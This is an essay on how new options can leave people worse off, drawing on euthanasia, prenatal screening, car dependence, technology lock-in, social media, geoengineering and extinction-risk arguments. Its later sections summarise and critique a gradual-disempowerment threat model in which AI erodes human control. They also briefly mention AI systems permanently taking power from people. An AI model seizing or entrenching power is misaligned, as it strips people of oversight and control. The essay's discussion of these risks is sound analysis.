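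Reliable commitments can also hurt people who learn something new after making them. Suppose the vegetarian restaurant sometimes runs out of food, leaving the woman with no lunch, which is worth 0 to her. At the other restaurant she could still eat the hamburger, worth 4, whenever the vegetarian dish ran out. If *q* is the chance of running out, the vegetarian restaurant is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average and the other is worth 6(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. She should commit to the vegetarian restaurant only if *q* is below one half. SEED's exceptions for emergencies reduced this kind of loss, and the bank could allow them safely because a client cannot easily fake a hospital bill.

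Personal commitment does not help the drivers, because a driver who vows never to use the new road arrives five minutes later than everyone else. The drivers need to close the road to everyone at once, and no driver can do that alone. The same difficulty arises in races between AI developers.

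## How a new option changes the ones a person already had

In Braess's example, a driver who ignores the new road finds her old route slower because other drivers change their routes. An offer can also change a person's old options before anyone accepts it. Someone invited to dinner can still spend the evening at home, but now she has to turn down her host to do it. Velleman (1992) uses this example in *Against the Right to Die* to argue that a legal right to help in dying could harm patients who never use it, and even some who use it wisely.

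### Velleman's argument

Velleman thinks that death can benefit a patient and that some people are morally entitled to help in dying. But he objects to a rule that would oblige caregivers to grant a patient's request in specified circumstances. If the law merely permitted euthanasia, a doctor could still refuse.

He also assumes that patients never make mistakes, so they choose death only when it is better for them than the alternative. One might expect the right to be harmless in that case. He argues that it would not be:

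1. Before the offer, the patient's being alive is simply a fact that she and the people around her have to cope with. Nobody thinks of her as having decided on it.
2. Once she has the option of dying, people see her as living by choice. They can hold her responsible for this choice, and so they can ask her to justify it.
3. She has good reason to care whether she can. Someone too ill to do much for herself may depend on other people's company for most of what she still enjoys, and she may lose it if they come to think her unreasonable.
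4. She will find it hard to convince them. Velleman thinks our culture has little respect for a passive and dependent life, and her relatives may be paying for her care in money or exhaustion. They need not say anything. People rarely discuss the subject openly, so she has to guess what they think, and she can reasonably guess that they feel the costs.
5. She may therefore be right to choose death once she has the option, even though she would have been best off without it.

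Suppose that going on living by default is worth 5 to her and dying now is worth 0. If having to justify herself lowers the value of living on by 6, then living on is worth −1 after the offer. She correctly chooses to die, and she is 5 worse off than before the offer. If having to justify herself lowers the value by only 3, she lives on at 2, so the offer leaves her 3 worse off even though she doesn't accept it.

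Velleman compares giving patients the option of dying to legalising duels in a society obsessed with honour. A man who refuses a challenge looks like a coward only because he could have accepted it. If the law effectively prevents duels, he has nothing to explain. Legalising duels again would give men a new reason to fight, and Velleman thinks the option of dying may likewise give patients new reasons to die.

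If doctors ask patients whether they want the option before offering it, they raise the subject anyway, just as asking a friend whether she would like an invitation usually puts her on the spot. A critic might say that most people can already end their lives, so the law adds nothing new. Velleman replies that we do not ordinarily see a colleague who arrives at work as having decided against suicide that morning. A formal offer would lead people to see a patient's survival as a choice, and that is enough for them to start expecting reasons for it.

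His last argument starts from the idea that a patient may see her death as a gift to her family, since it could relieve them of costs and work. People often decline a large favour because they don't want the other person to feel obliged to offer it. But a right to die guarantees that the patient can do this favour, so her family cannot rule it out. They can tell her they don't want her to die, but she may not believe them. Velleman admits that he does not fully understand the ethics of gifts, and this is the least developed part of his case.

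### How finely to describe an option

Before the offer, the patient's only option is to live by default. Afterwards, she can die or live having refused to die. Declining the offer does not return her to living by default, so the new set of options does not contain the old one, and the everyday argument does not apply.

We could instead describe both situations as "living". Her set then grows from {living} to {living, dying}, but the everyday argument still fails, this time because it assumed that living would be worth as much to her as before, and its value has fallen from 5 to −1. The harm to her is the same under either description. The descriptions differ only in whether she lost an option or kept one that got worse.

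How we describe the options matters more for the general claim that a larger set is at least as good as any smaller set it contains. A defender of this claim could say that the patient is no counterexample because she got a different set, not a larger one. But the same reply would work against every counterexample, since strawberry jam chosen from six jars could also be described as a different option from strawberry jam chosen from 24. If we describe every option as including the set it came from, two different sets never have a member in common, so no set contains another. The claim then has no exceptions only because it never applies to anything, and nobody could use it to argue for offering people another jam or a right to die.

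We therefore need a rule for deciding which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposed one in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to deal with a similar problem, which is that people can make almost any inconsistent preferences look consistent by describing the outcomes in enough detail. On his rule, two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The number of other jars on the table is not in itself a reason to prefer one pot of strawberry jam to another. But a patient who now has to explain to her son every week why she is still alive has a reason to prefer her life before the offer.

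This rule still depends on a judgment about what people can reasonably care about, and people who disagree about euthanasia may disagree about that too. A useful test is whether someone can describe the loss without mentioning the new option. The patient can, because she has more explaining to do and worries more about losing her friends. The dinner guest can too, because she has disappointed her host. Someone who can only say that the jam now comes from a longer list has not identified a loss.

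A new option can also make an old one better. Where the law forbids divorce, the fact that a couple stays together is little evidence of how they feel. If they are free to leave, they stay by choice, and many couples would prefer that. A patient who has considered dying and decided against it may value her life more for having chosen it. Velleman's point about sets shows that an offer can harm even someone who chooses perfectly. Whether such offers usually do harm depends on how patients and the people around them respond.

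### Prenatal testing

In *The Tentative Pregnancy* (1986), the sociologist Barbara Katz Rothman described how amniocentesis changed pregnancy. A doctor uses a needle to take fluid from around the fetus for testing, and at the time women had to wait weeks for the results. Many of the women Rothman interviewed held back from thinking of themselves as expecting a baby, because they might still end the pregnancy. Even if the news was good, they had spent part of the pregnancy in doubt. A woman who declined the test avoided the wait, but she had now chosen to go without information that women before the test could not have had.

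A newer test, non-invasive prenatal testing, looks for the same kinds of condition using DNA in the mother's blood. Women can have it earlier in pregnancy, and it carries no risk of miscarriage. It probably eases the problem Rothman described, at least for women who get good news, but it may make the offer harder to refuse. A woman could decline amniocentesis because it might cause a miscarriage, and few people would question that, but she can't give that reason for declining a blood test.

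In *Attributions for disability*, Marteau and Drake (1995) tested a claim very close to Velleman's second step. Pregnant women, members of the general public, geneticists and obstetricians in Germany, Portugal and the UK each read one of two descriptions of a mother whose child had Down's syndrome. In one she had declined a prenatal test, and in the other the hospital had never offered her one. They then rated how much control she had over the outcome and how much she was to blame. In every country and group, whether she had declined a test affected these ratings more than anything else. People saw the mother who had declined as having had control, and they partly blamed her.

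This is good evidence that people can judge a result differently depending on whether someone refused an offer or never received one. But the mother was fictional, and the researchers asked directly about blame, which may have prompted people to think of it. Marteau and Drake wanted replications that used people's own words and included people with personal experience of such births.

Norwegian midwives in *A much valued tool that also brings ethical dilemmas* reported a similar attitude among health professionals, who could see the few women who refused an ultrasound scan as irresponsible. One midwife said that refusing almost made a woman a bad mother.

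Women facing the decision report less pressure than one might expect from this. *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test* (van der Meij, Njio and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 751 pregnant women in the Netherlands just after counselling about the tests. Among those who planned to decline, 15 per cent felt pressure from society to accept, while 68 per cent said they did not. Among those who planned to accept, 3 per cent felt pressure to do so. Most women in both groups disagreed that people judge parents for having a child with Down's syndrome.

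These results suggest that most women can refuse without feeling pushed. The survey probably missed some who could not, because only about half the recipients returned the questionnaire, and highly educated women were overrepresented. The women also answered during pregnancy, while the blame in Marteau and Drake's experiment came after a child was born with the condition. A woman who feels no pressure when she refuses the test might still face criticism a year later.

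The way a health service offers screening may also matter. Dutch counsellors first ask a pregnant woman whether she wants to hear about screening, and explain the tests only if she says yes. Velleman would expect this first question to cause some of the same trouble as the offer, but a woman may find it much easier to turn down information than a test. Denmark presents screening as something women can opt out of, and far more women there have it. The first question may explain only part of this gap, since van der Meij and colleagues mention cost and attitudes to abortion among the reasons for the low Dutch figure.

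Stith extends the worry to the child, who may suffer from knowing that her mother could have chosen not to have her. Whether she does seems to depend a great deal on the family, since a child might feel that her parents' acceptance was conditional or might be glad to know that they wanted her.

### Enhancement and responsibility

The philosopher Michael Sandel extends the worry about responsibility to people's traits in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), which opposes using genetic engineering to improve healthy people. A coach can already blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and if players could choose their height, the coach could also blame him for being short.

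Once a treatment to increase height is available, a short player loses something even if he refuses it and nobody else takes it, because his being short is now the result of his decision rather than chance. Sandel also fears that such options would weaken solidarity. People who know that their valuable talents are partly luck have some reason to share what they earn. If everyone could have chosen such talents, successful people might come to think that those with less have only themselves to blame.

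If added responsibility were enough to condemn a new option, it would condemn the measles vaccine. Before the vaccine existed, nobody could blame parents for leaving a child unvaccinated. Now people can, and some parents resent it, but hardly anyone would give up the vaccine to spare them, because the child's protection matters far more than the parents' discomfort. Sandel's worry carries more weight against most enhancements, since they would bring smaller benefits than a vaccine, but one still has to weigh the added responsibility against those benefits.

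It also matters whether the blame is fair. If a treatment is expensive or dangerous, the short player has good reasons to refuse it, and a coach who blames him is unreasonable. Critics of Sandel can say that we should correct the coach instead of withholding the treatment. This works if attitudes change quickly enough, but until they do, the player has to live with his coach.

### What the Oregon figures can show

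In Oregon, terminally ill adults have been able to get lethal drugs from a doctor since 1997. The patient must be capable of making the decision, be expected to live six months or less, and take the drugs herself. No doctor has to take part, so the law is closer to an explicit permission than to the right that Velleman mainly opposes. But he worries about explicit permissions too, because a published rule encourages patients to ask for help dying and could expose them to pressure to ask.

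According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 400 people died in 2025 after taking drugs prescribed under the law, about 1 per cent of all deaths in the state. Of these, 159 (39.8 per cent) had been concerned about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers. More had been concerned about losing autonomy (89 per cent), being less able to do what they enjoyed (89 per cent) and losing dignity (65 per cent).

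The 159 patients who were concerned about being a burden may not support Velleman's worry. A patient can have several concerns, and the figures don't show which one led to the decision. Very ill people also worry about being a burden where they have no legal way to end their lives, so the law may not have caused the concern. And a patient may want to spare her family without being pressured, although Velleman's argument about gifts suggests that this choice is not always as free as it looks.

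The proportion was 47.1 per cent over the whole period from 1998 to 2023, so it has not risen as the law has become more familiar. This counts slightly against the idea that a right to die gradually turns into a duty to die. But the figure covers only people who took the drugs and died, so it leaves out anyone who felt they had to justify staying alive and stayed alive anyway.

Defenders of the law can point to the people who obtain the drugs and do not take them. By January 2026, the Oregon Health Authority knew the following about the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025:

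| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drugs and died | 358 | 56% |
| Did not take them and died of other causes | 100 | 16% |
| Died, but not known whether they took them | 80 | 13% |
| Not known whether they died or took them | 99 | 16% |

(The other 42 of the 400 deaths involved prescriptions from earlier years.) The share who never take the drugs could end up between 16 and 44 per cent, depending on the unknown cases. Some of these people may have benefited only from having the drugs in the house. A patient who fears what her last weeks will be like may bear the present better if she knows she can end her life. She then benefits from the option without using it.

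However, the summary does not include the reasons these 100 people never took the drugs. Some may have died sooner than they expected or become too ill to swallow, and others may have changed their minds. They had also all asked for a prescription, so their experience is weak evidence about patients who never wanted the option. The law could burden those patients while comforting the people who asked. A better test would be to ask terminally ill people who do not want to die, in places with and without such a law, whether they feel they have to explain themselves.

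### The case for offering the option anyway

The defenders' best answer starts from Velleman's own distinction between arguing that an offer can harm people, as he does, and arguing that the law should prohibit it. In the 1992 article, he says that he has not weighed his argument against the opposing considerations and is far from an overall verdict.

A later version of *Against the Right to Die*, from 2015, takes up an objection from the philosopher Dan Brock. Patients may already refuse life-sustaining treatment, so some already have the option of dying, and having it may harm some of them just as a right to euthanasia would. Velleman replies that the law has to tolerate this harm because doctors have no right to treat people against their will. He adds that if he thought people had a moral right to end their lives, he would protect that right too, without considering arguments about the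 consequences. He thinks they have no such right, for separate reasons concerning the dignity of persons.

Someone who believes in such a moral right can therefore accept every step of Velleman's argument and still support the law. That person disagrees with him about whether the right exists, which the argument about options cannot settle.

Justifying a ban on an option takes more than showing that the option can do harm. *Imposing Options on People in Poverty* argues that a legal market in organs would in fact harm people in poverty, and seriously enough to justify a ban. Someone in poverty might do best to sell a kidney once it is legal, yet be better off if she were not allowed to. For example, a lender might refuse her more time to pay because she still has something to sell. Like Velleman's argument, the paper's is not paternalistic, since it does not claim that poor people would choose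 badly.

A defender of euthanasia who does not rely on a moral right has to compare gains with losses. Suppose another patient is in so much pain that living on is worth −8 to her, while dying is worth 0. Having the option to die gains her 8, which is more than the 5 or the 3 that the earlier patient lost. Whether the law does more good than harm then depends on how many patients of each kind there are, and we cannot tell this from the Oregon figures.

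Velleman would let doctors decide, because he doubts that any general rule could pick out the patients who would welcome the option. That depends too much on how each patient and her family would take it. He would at most permit doctors to offer it, and he sometimes thinks the best policy would be to leave the existing prohibitions in place and quietly stop enforcing them. He concedes that some patients who need help in dying would not get it. Without written rules, it would also be harder to tell when a doctor had acted badly.

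Leaving the offer to doctors may also make one of the harms worse. Velleman says offering a student extra lessons can damage his confidence, because it implies he is falling behind. Offering the lessons to the whole class implies nothing about any one student. Similarly, if doctors raise euthanasia only with patients they think would be better off dead, a patient who receives the offer can infer that her doctor thinks this about her. A legal right she already knows about does not single her out.

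Oregon's assisted-dying law still singles out people who are expected to die within six months, and some of them may take it as a judgment on lives like theirs. Opening the law to every adult would weaken that message, but many more people would then be living by choice and could be asked to explain that choice.

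## How widely adopted technologies replace earlier options

Velleman and Sandel worry about particular options, such as help in dying or a treatment to make people taller. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, defends new options in general. In *What Technology Wants* (Carnegie Council, 2010), the record of a talk about his book of the same name, Kelly says people have a moral obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world, largely because technology multiplies choices.

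Kelly grants that people may use a new tool for harm as often as for good. But he argues in *The Positive Balance of Technology* that the tool also gives them a choice they did not have before, which is itself good. This benefit is small, but he thinks it is enough because it compounds. If people create 1 per cent more than they destroy each year, they end a century with 2.7 times what they started with.

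He also thinks people owe each other new tools. In a passage reposted in Culture Making's *A tool which will unleash the fullest in someone else*, he writes that a million people a day move to cities to increase their choices, and that some people's talents may need tools that don't exist yet. A woman with a gift for directing films could not have used it in 1750. The Amish, who do without much modern technology, may be content with their own choices, but they invent few tools for people like her.

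Kelly's 1 per cent is a net figure, so he has to subtract the choices that technology destroys. He also believes that technology's power to alter people is overtaking their power to alter it, and a reviewer in American Scientist asks why anyone should then expect choices to expand. Kelly's reply, quoted in Bookforum, is that technology's own agenda is above all "maximizing possibilities for us", which repeats the claim without supporting it. The migrants are better evidence, because they often know what village life offers and leave anyway. But someone may move to a city because the village has lost options it used to have, such as a school and a bus service.

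### How the car replaced walking

The social critic Ivan Illich described how a popular technology can remove the alternatives to it in a chapter of *Energy and Equity* (1973) on what he called radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the supply of a product. If Coca-Cola sells the only soft drink in town, a thirsty person can still drink water. In a radical monopoly, a whole type of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need that people used to meet for themselves.

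Suppose 1,000 people walk to a grocer who needs 600 customers to stay open. A supermarket opens on the edge of town, and each person who starts driving there saves £4 a week. After the first 400 switch, the grocer is still open, so the people who walk there lose nothing. When one more switches, the grocer closes, and the 599 remaining customers each lose the equivalent of £6 a week. In total, the drivers gain £1,604 a week and the walkers lose £3,594.

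Some of the walkers then buy cars, because driving to the supermarket is better than having no shop. These new drivers would rather have the grocer back, but the rise in car ownership looks like evidence that people prefer driving. People who are too young, ill or poor to drive do not have that option. Employers and clinics may then move to sites with plenty of parking, and each move gives more people a reason to drive.

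Illich estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. Comparing this with walking is a little unfair, since a driver can reach places that no walker could. The comparison is strongest for trips that are long only because shops and jobs have moved away.

Adoption is only part of the explanation. The Daily Parker's *Auto-oriented development is a radical monopoly* (2023) attributes much of the extra mileage to land-use laws that spread destinations apart. Where the law keeps shops out of residential streets, people have no grocer to walk to, even if few of them want cars. Widespread driving need not eliminate the alternatives. Most Dutch households own a car, yet people in the Netherlands make about a quarter of their trips by bicycle.

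### Arthur's model of lock-in

An option can also fail to improve, and so lose out, because too few people use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied two technologies that each get better as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects with use the same one.

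Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and 0.1 more for each person who has already adopted it. Technology B is worth 6 at first but gains 0.3 with each adopter. People arrive one at a time, and each picks whichever is worth more when she arrives.

| Number of earlier adopters | Value of A if all of them chose A | Value of B if all of them chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
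| 100 | 20 | 36 |

The first person picks A, which makes A better for the second, who also picks it, and so on. The 101st person gets 20 from A. She would get only 6 from B, because nobody has used it. If A had never existed, the 100 people before her would have used B, and she would have got 36 from it. Adding A therefore helps the first 20 people and harms everyone after the 21st, even though each of them chooses correctly and can still choose B.

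Lock-in is a situation that has become very hard to leave, whether or not anyone chose it. If a government acts at the start, it can pay 14 people a total of about 29 to adopt B, after which others will adopt it without being paid. If it waits until 100 people have adopted A, it has to pay 47 people a total of about 334. But at the start, it may not know that B would improve faster than A.

In Arthur's model, chance can decide which technology wins. Suppose half of all buyers value A at 9 more than B, the other half value B at 9 more than A, they arrive in random order, and each purchase makes the chosen technology worth 2 more. Once one technology is five buyers ahead, its lead is worth 10, which outweighs any buyer's preference, so everyone after that chooses it. This happens after 25 buyers on average, and either technology is equally likely to win. Arthur adds that buyers who try to predict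 what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

In the model, an inferior technology can win, but economists disagree about how often this has happened. The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, though Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better rival layout was weak.

### Would users prefer that TikTok did not exist?

Illich's argument implies that people may rely on a product and still wish that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this with American college students in 2023, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would want for deactivating their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer then drew an offer, which a student could receive only if she had asked for that much or less. Asking for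 more than she wanted could therefore only make her miss an offer she would have accepted.

The researchers then described a large-scale deactivation at the student's university. They asked how much she would want to be paid to leave if they had asked all the other participating students to leave too. Finally, they asked her to choose for everyone, herself included, and found out how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for all of them to leave together.

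| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Amount non-users would pay for users to leave | $65 | $39 |

The $55 in the first row is how much better off the average user is using TikTok than being the only one who has left it. It does not show that TikTok makes users better off overall, because the average user is $24 worse off than on a campus where nobody has TikTok. Someone who left alone would lose a further $55, making her $79 worse off than on a campus without it. The same sum for Instagram is $53. Non-users, meaning students who had not been active on the platform in the past month, gave somewhat lower figures, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, as one would expect if those who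 suffer most from being left out tend to use the platform. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from only 25 people.

Users also disagreed, which the averages do not show. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence. When Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked students directly whether they would rather live in a world without the platform, the order was reversed, with 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users saying yes (*Product market traps in social media*, 2026). Many users clearly feel trapped, but the experiment does not establish how many.

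No campus shut down its accounts. The researchers had promised a shutdown only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platforms' existence even less. More than two-fifths of TikTok users and over half of Instagram users refused to take part. Those who refused the Instagram study were less likely to want a world without Instagram (39 per cent, against 57 per cent of those who agreed to take part), so the averages probably overstate the harm to students as a whole. Students valued the existence of map apps highly, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the results.

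The second row of the table suggests that a voluntary pact to leave TikTok would be hard to keep. Users still wanted $39 to leave when fewer of their friends were on it, perhaps because they would enjoy being among the few who remained. As with Braess's road, each person gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit most of them.

Companies can profit from making it unpleasant not to use their product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark texts from people without an iPhone. The bubbles may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, similarly reports that a platform can keep users without addicting them if leaving is worse than staying. Bursztyn and colleagues favour rules against designs that increase the fear of missing out. Such rules would help non-users directly, and people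 who enjoy the platforms could go on using them.

### Solar geoengineering and cuts in emissions

People may also neglect an older option because they expect a new one to arrive. Critics of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, fear that the prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gases. In the most studied method, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, and Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 temporarily cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. The method would leave carbon dioxide in the air, where it would keep making the oceans more acidic.

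The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen made an influential case for research in 2006, when he despaired of governments cutting emissions fast enough. Supporters often argue that research gives future people another choice. If warming becomes disastrous, they say, people will be better off having a studied method than an unstudied one, without ever having to use it.

Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, objects that the people offering future generations the choice of geoengineering are also creating the emergency, and could still cut emissions. Leaving their successors an untested technology does not fulfil their duty to them. Gardiner also points out that there are other ways to prepare future generations, such as paying for adaptation or cleaner energy, and that a generation that wants to avoid costs has a motive to pick the cheapest.

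A supporter of research can accept all of this and reply that the neighbour still needs the ladder. That reply is a good one if research doesn't affect emissions, but weaker if the prospect of geoengineering leads people to cut emissions less. Suppose climate damage would be 100 without geoengineering, and that geoengineering would reduce it by 30 per cent but has only an even chance of being usable. If emissions stay the same, research lowers the expected damage to 85. If smaller emissions cuts raise the damage without geoengineering to 120, the expected damage is 102, and the research has made matters worse. The break-even point is an increase of about 18 per cent in the damage without geoengineering.

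Experiments on the public have mostly not found this effect. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people a chance to spend money on reducing emissions. Those who had read about geoengineering spent more, apparently because it alarmed them. In *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, Malcolm Fairbrother (2016) found that a short description of geoengineering had no effect on most British people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.

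These results are reassuring about voters who hear of geoengineering for the first time, but they provide little evidence about a finance minister looking for a reason to postpone a carbon tax, or an oil company that wants to supply that reason. If such people relied on geoengineering for decades, it would also become hard to stop. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while the carbon dioxide stays, so a sudden halt would bring back most of the masked warming within a decade or two.

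In *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues propose that governments give up the option of using solar geoengineering. States would agree not to deploy it, fund its development, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments. Biermann and colleagues argue that no existing institution could govern it fairly, and that speculation about it weakens the commitment to cut emissions. Edward Parson and colleagues (2024) replied that such restrictions would keep governments ignorant about a decision they may have to make anyway. Critics also doubt that a state facing catastrophe would keep to the agreement. A state that broke it would be using a technology that scientists understood less well because of the ban.

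Governments have not agreed on how to handle solar geoengineering. African environment ministers called for an international non-use mechanism in 2023, and in 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even to set up an expert group. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments, the company Stardust raised $60 million to develop the technology privately, and Florida made it a crime to release substances into the atmosphere for this purpose. A ban on public research would not necessarily stop private research, which is a serious weakness in any agreement that some countries decline to join.

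### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the adoption of AI could take away people's influence over their own societies, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in these ways.

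Suppose AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply than people. A company that keeps human managers in charge then loses business to one that uses AI instead, so its owners can ignore the new option only while few competitors take it. Wages fall, so people's spending has less influence on what companies make. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens for taxes. If AI systems also staff the police and the army, there are no human officers or soldiers who could refuse an order.

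They expect something similar in culture. Once AI systems carry much of people's conversation and entertainment, a person who avoids them misses out on more and more, as the students feared they would without Instagram. Eventually some parts of culture might be closed to anyone without an AI intermediary, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another can shift the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from a severe one, in which people can't afford land, energy or food. They conclude that the severe outcome could end in human extinction.

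Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, replies that humans were never in control. Any single person is already powerless against a society that unites against her, yet societies rarely do. The post expects AI to be widely owned and sees no reason why American and Chinese systems should collude against people. The point about ownership is a fair challenge, but the point about collusion does not answer the concern, because people can lose options without any collusion, as when the drivers put the grocer out of business.

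*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, because people without wages could still own shares and have AI systems invest for them. This is a good answer for people who own something when the change begins, as long as the state keeps protecting their property. But people who lost their savings in that world could not replace them by working, as a worker can today.

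Another reply accepts the prediction but denies that the outcome would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison works for the mild outcome but is less reassuring about the severe one, because the aristocrats' successors were other humans, who needed the same food and air and so had their own reasons to maintain the supply.

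Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops all make the problem worse, whereas in history people have noticed what a technology was doing to them, organised, and changed its course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. That may be true, but companies have often lost such fights, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely companies are to lose this one.

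Whether people could reverse the change would depend largely on when they resisted. Residents who lose their grocer can still vote for a council that will bring shops back, because they keep their votes when the shop closes. Workers can strike against automation only while their employers still need them, so if they wait until the harm is obvious, they may already have lost their best means of undoing it.

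## Keeping humanity's future open: survival, reflection and lock-in

People who have lost control of their institutions may one day regain it, but nobody can reverse human extinction. Some philosophers use this difference to argue for survival. Suppose we do not know whether humanity's future will contain more good than bad. If humanity survives, later generations can learn more and still choose extinction if they expect more bad than good. Uncertainty about the future would then be a reason to prevent extinction now, much as uncertainty about a building project can be a reason to wait.

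The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of the option value argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He wrote that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He concluded that we must prevent any existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or its permanent and drastic failure to achieve what it could. The philosopher William MacAskill was blunter in a 2014 passage quoted in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. He wrote that if humanity continues, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", and added that greatly reducing the population might be a more realistic option.

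This argument is meant for people who fear that the future may contain more suffering than happiness, for example because humans will farm animals on other planets or create computer programs that can suffer. Optimists do not need it, since they already think survival is good.

### What later generations would have to do

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a milder option than extinction: later generations could decide not to settle space, which wouldn't require anyone to die. They focus on this decision because space has room for far more beings than Earth does, so most of the good or harm that humanity might ever do would happen there.

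Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour preventing extinction, but they think this option adds only a little to the case, because later generations could use it well only if they were better placed than we are in four ways. They would need values closer to those we would hold after careful reflection, a better idea of what settling space would be like, a willingness to act on moral reasons even when expansion would make them rich, and enough coordination to stop any group from setting off on its own. Progress on three of these is not enough. For example, a wise and unselfish civilisation would still end up with settlements if it could not stop one group from leaving.

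If each of the four conditions had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, there would be only a 24 per cent chance of meeting all four. The conditions are probably correlated, since a society that thinks carefully about morality is also more likely to cooperate. This correlation makes a society more likely to meet all four, but it also means that the societies that do will mostly be ones that were doing well anyway.

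Later generations would not need to share our values exactly. Suppose we cared only about preventing suffering, and they divided their efforts equally between preventing suffering, gaining knowledge and creating beauty. They might still prevent more suffering than we would, because they would know much more about how to do it.

### The option is missing where it matters most

Oswald-Drummond (2023), in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, argues that people in a terrible future are very unlikely to be able and willing to reflect carefully and then agree to stop. If they were, their world would probably not be so terrible. The argument mainly concerns "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

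Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, reaches the same conclusion by separating ability from motivation. A dictator may be able to end a cruel regime but not want to, while his subjects want to but can't. Only a civilisation with both can use the option to end itself. But such a civilisation could usually fix whatever was wrong, so it would have reason to end itself only if nothing else would help.

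This argument is a little too strong, because well-meaning people can do great harm by mistake. A kind and capable civilisation might run billions of programs for centuries before discovering that they suffer. Its future would have been bad until then, and the discovery would make it change course. Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes at length, allows for such cases and thinks option value does make preventing extinction somewhat more important. But this civilisation would rewrite its programs or turn them off, and would have no reason to end its own existence. The example therefore supports keeping wise people in charge more than it supports relying on humanity's ability to end itself.

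Anthony DiGiovanni, in a beginner's guide to s-risks that Oswald-Drummond also quotes, describes two ways humanity could avoid extinction but still lose the option. People might settle distant stars before they had reflected enough, and the distances between settlements would then make coordination very hard. If people on Earth changed their minds, a colony a thousand light years away would not hear about it for a thousand years. Or AI systems might permanently take power from people, and human reflection would then no longer affect what happens.

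The option's value to a pessimist therefore depends on why she is pessimistic. One pessimist may expect decent people to run the future but be unsure whether any amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering. Her descendants may be able to settle that question, so she has good reason to leave it to them. Another may be sure of her values but afraid that selfish or cruel people will take over. She gains almost nothing by leaving the decision to them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw this distinction themselves.

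### An example with invented numbers

The following numbers are made up to show how the objection works. Extinction now is worth 0, and so is a bad future that people stop in time.

| Future | Probability | Value if it continues | Chance that people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Mildly bad | 0.2 | −50 | 0.8 |
| Terrible | 0.2 | −350 | 0.02 |

If nobody could ever stop a bad future, survival would be worth 60 − 10 − 70 = −20 on average. If people always stopped bad futures, it would be worth 60. With the chances in the table, it is worth

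60 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 50) − (0.2 × 0.98 × 350) = 60 − 2 − 68.6 = −10.6.

The ability to stop raises the value of survival by 9.4, but with these numbers survival is still worse than extinction.

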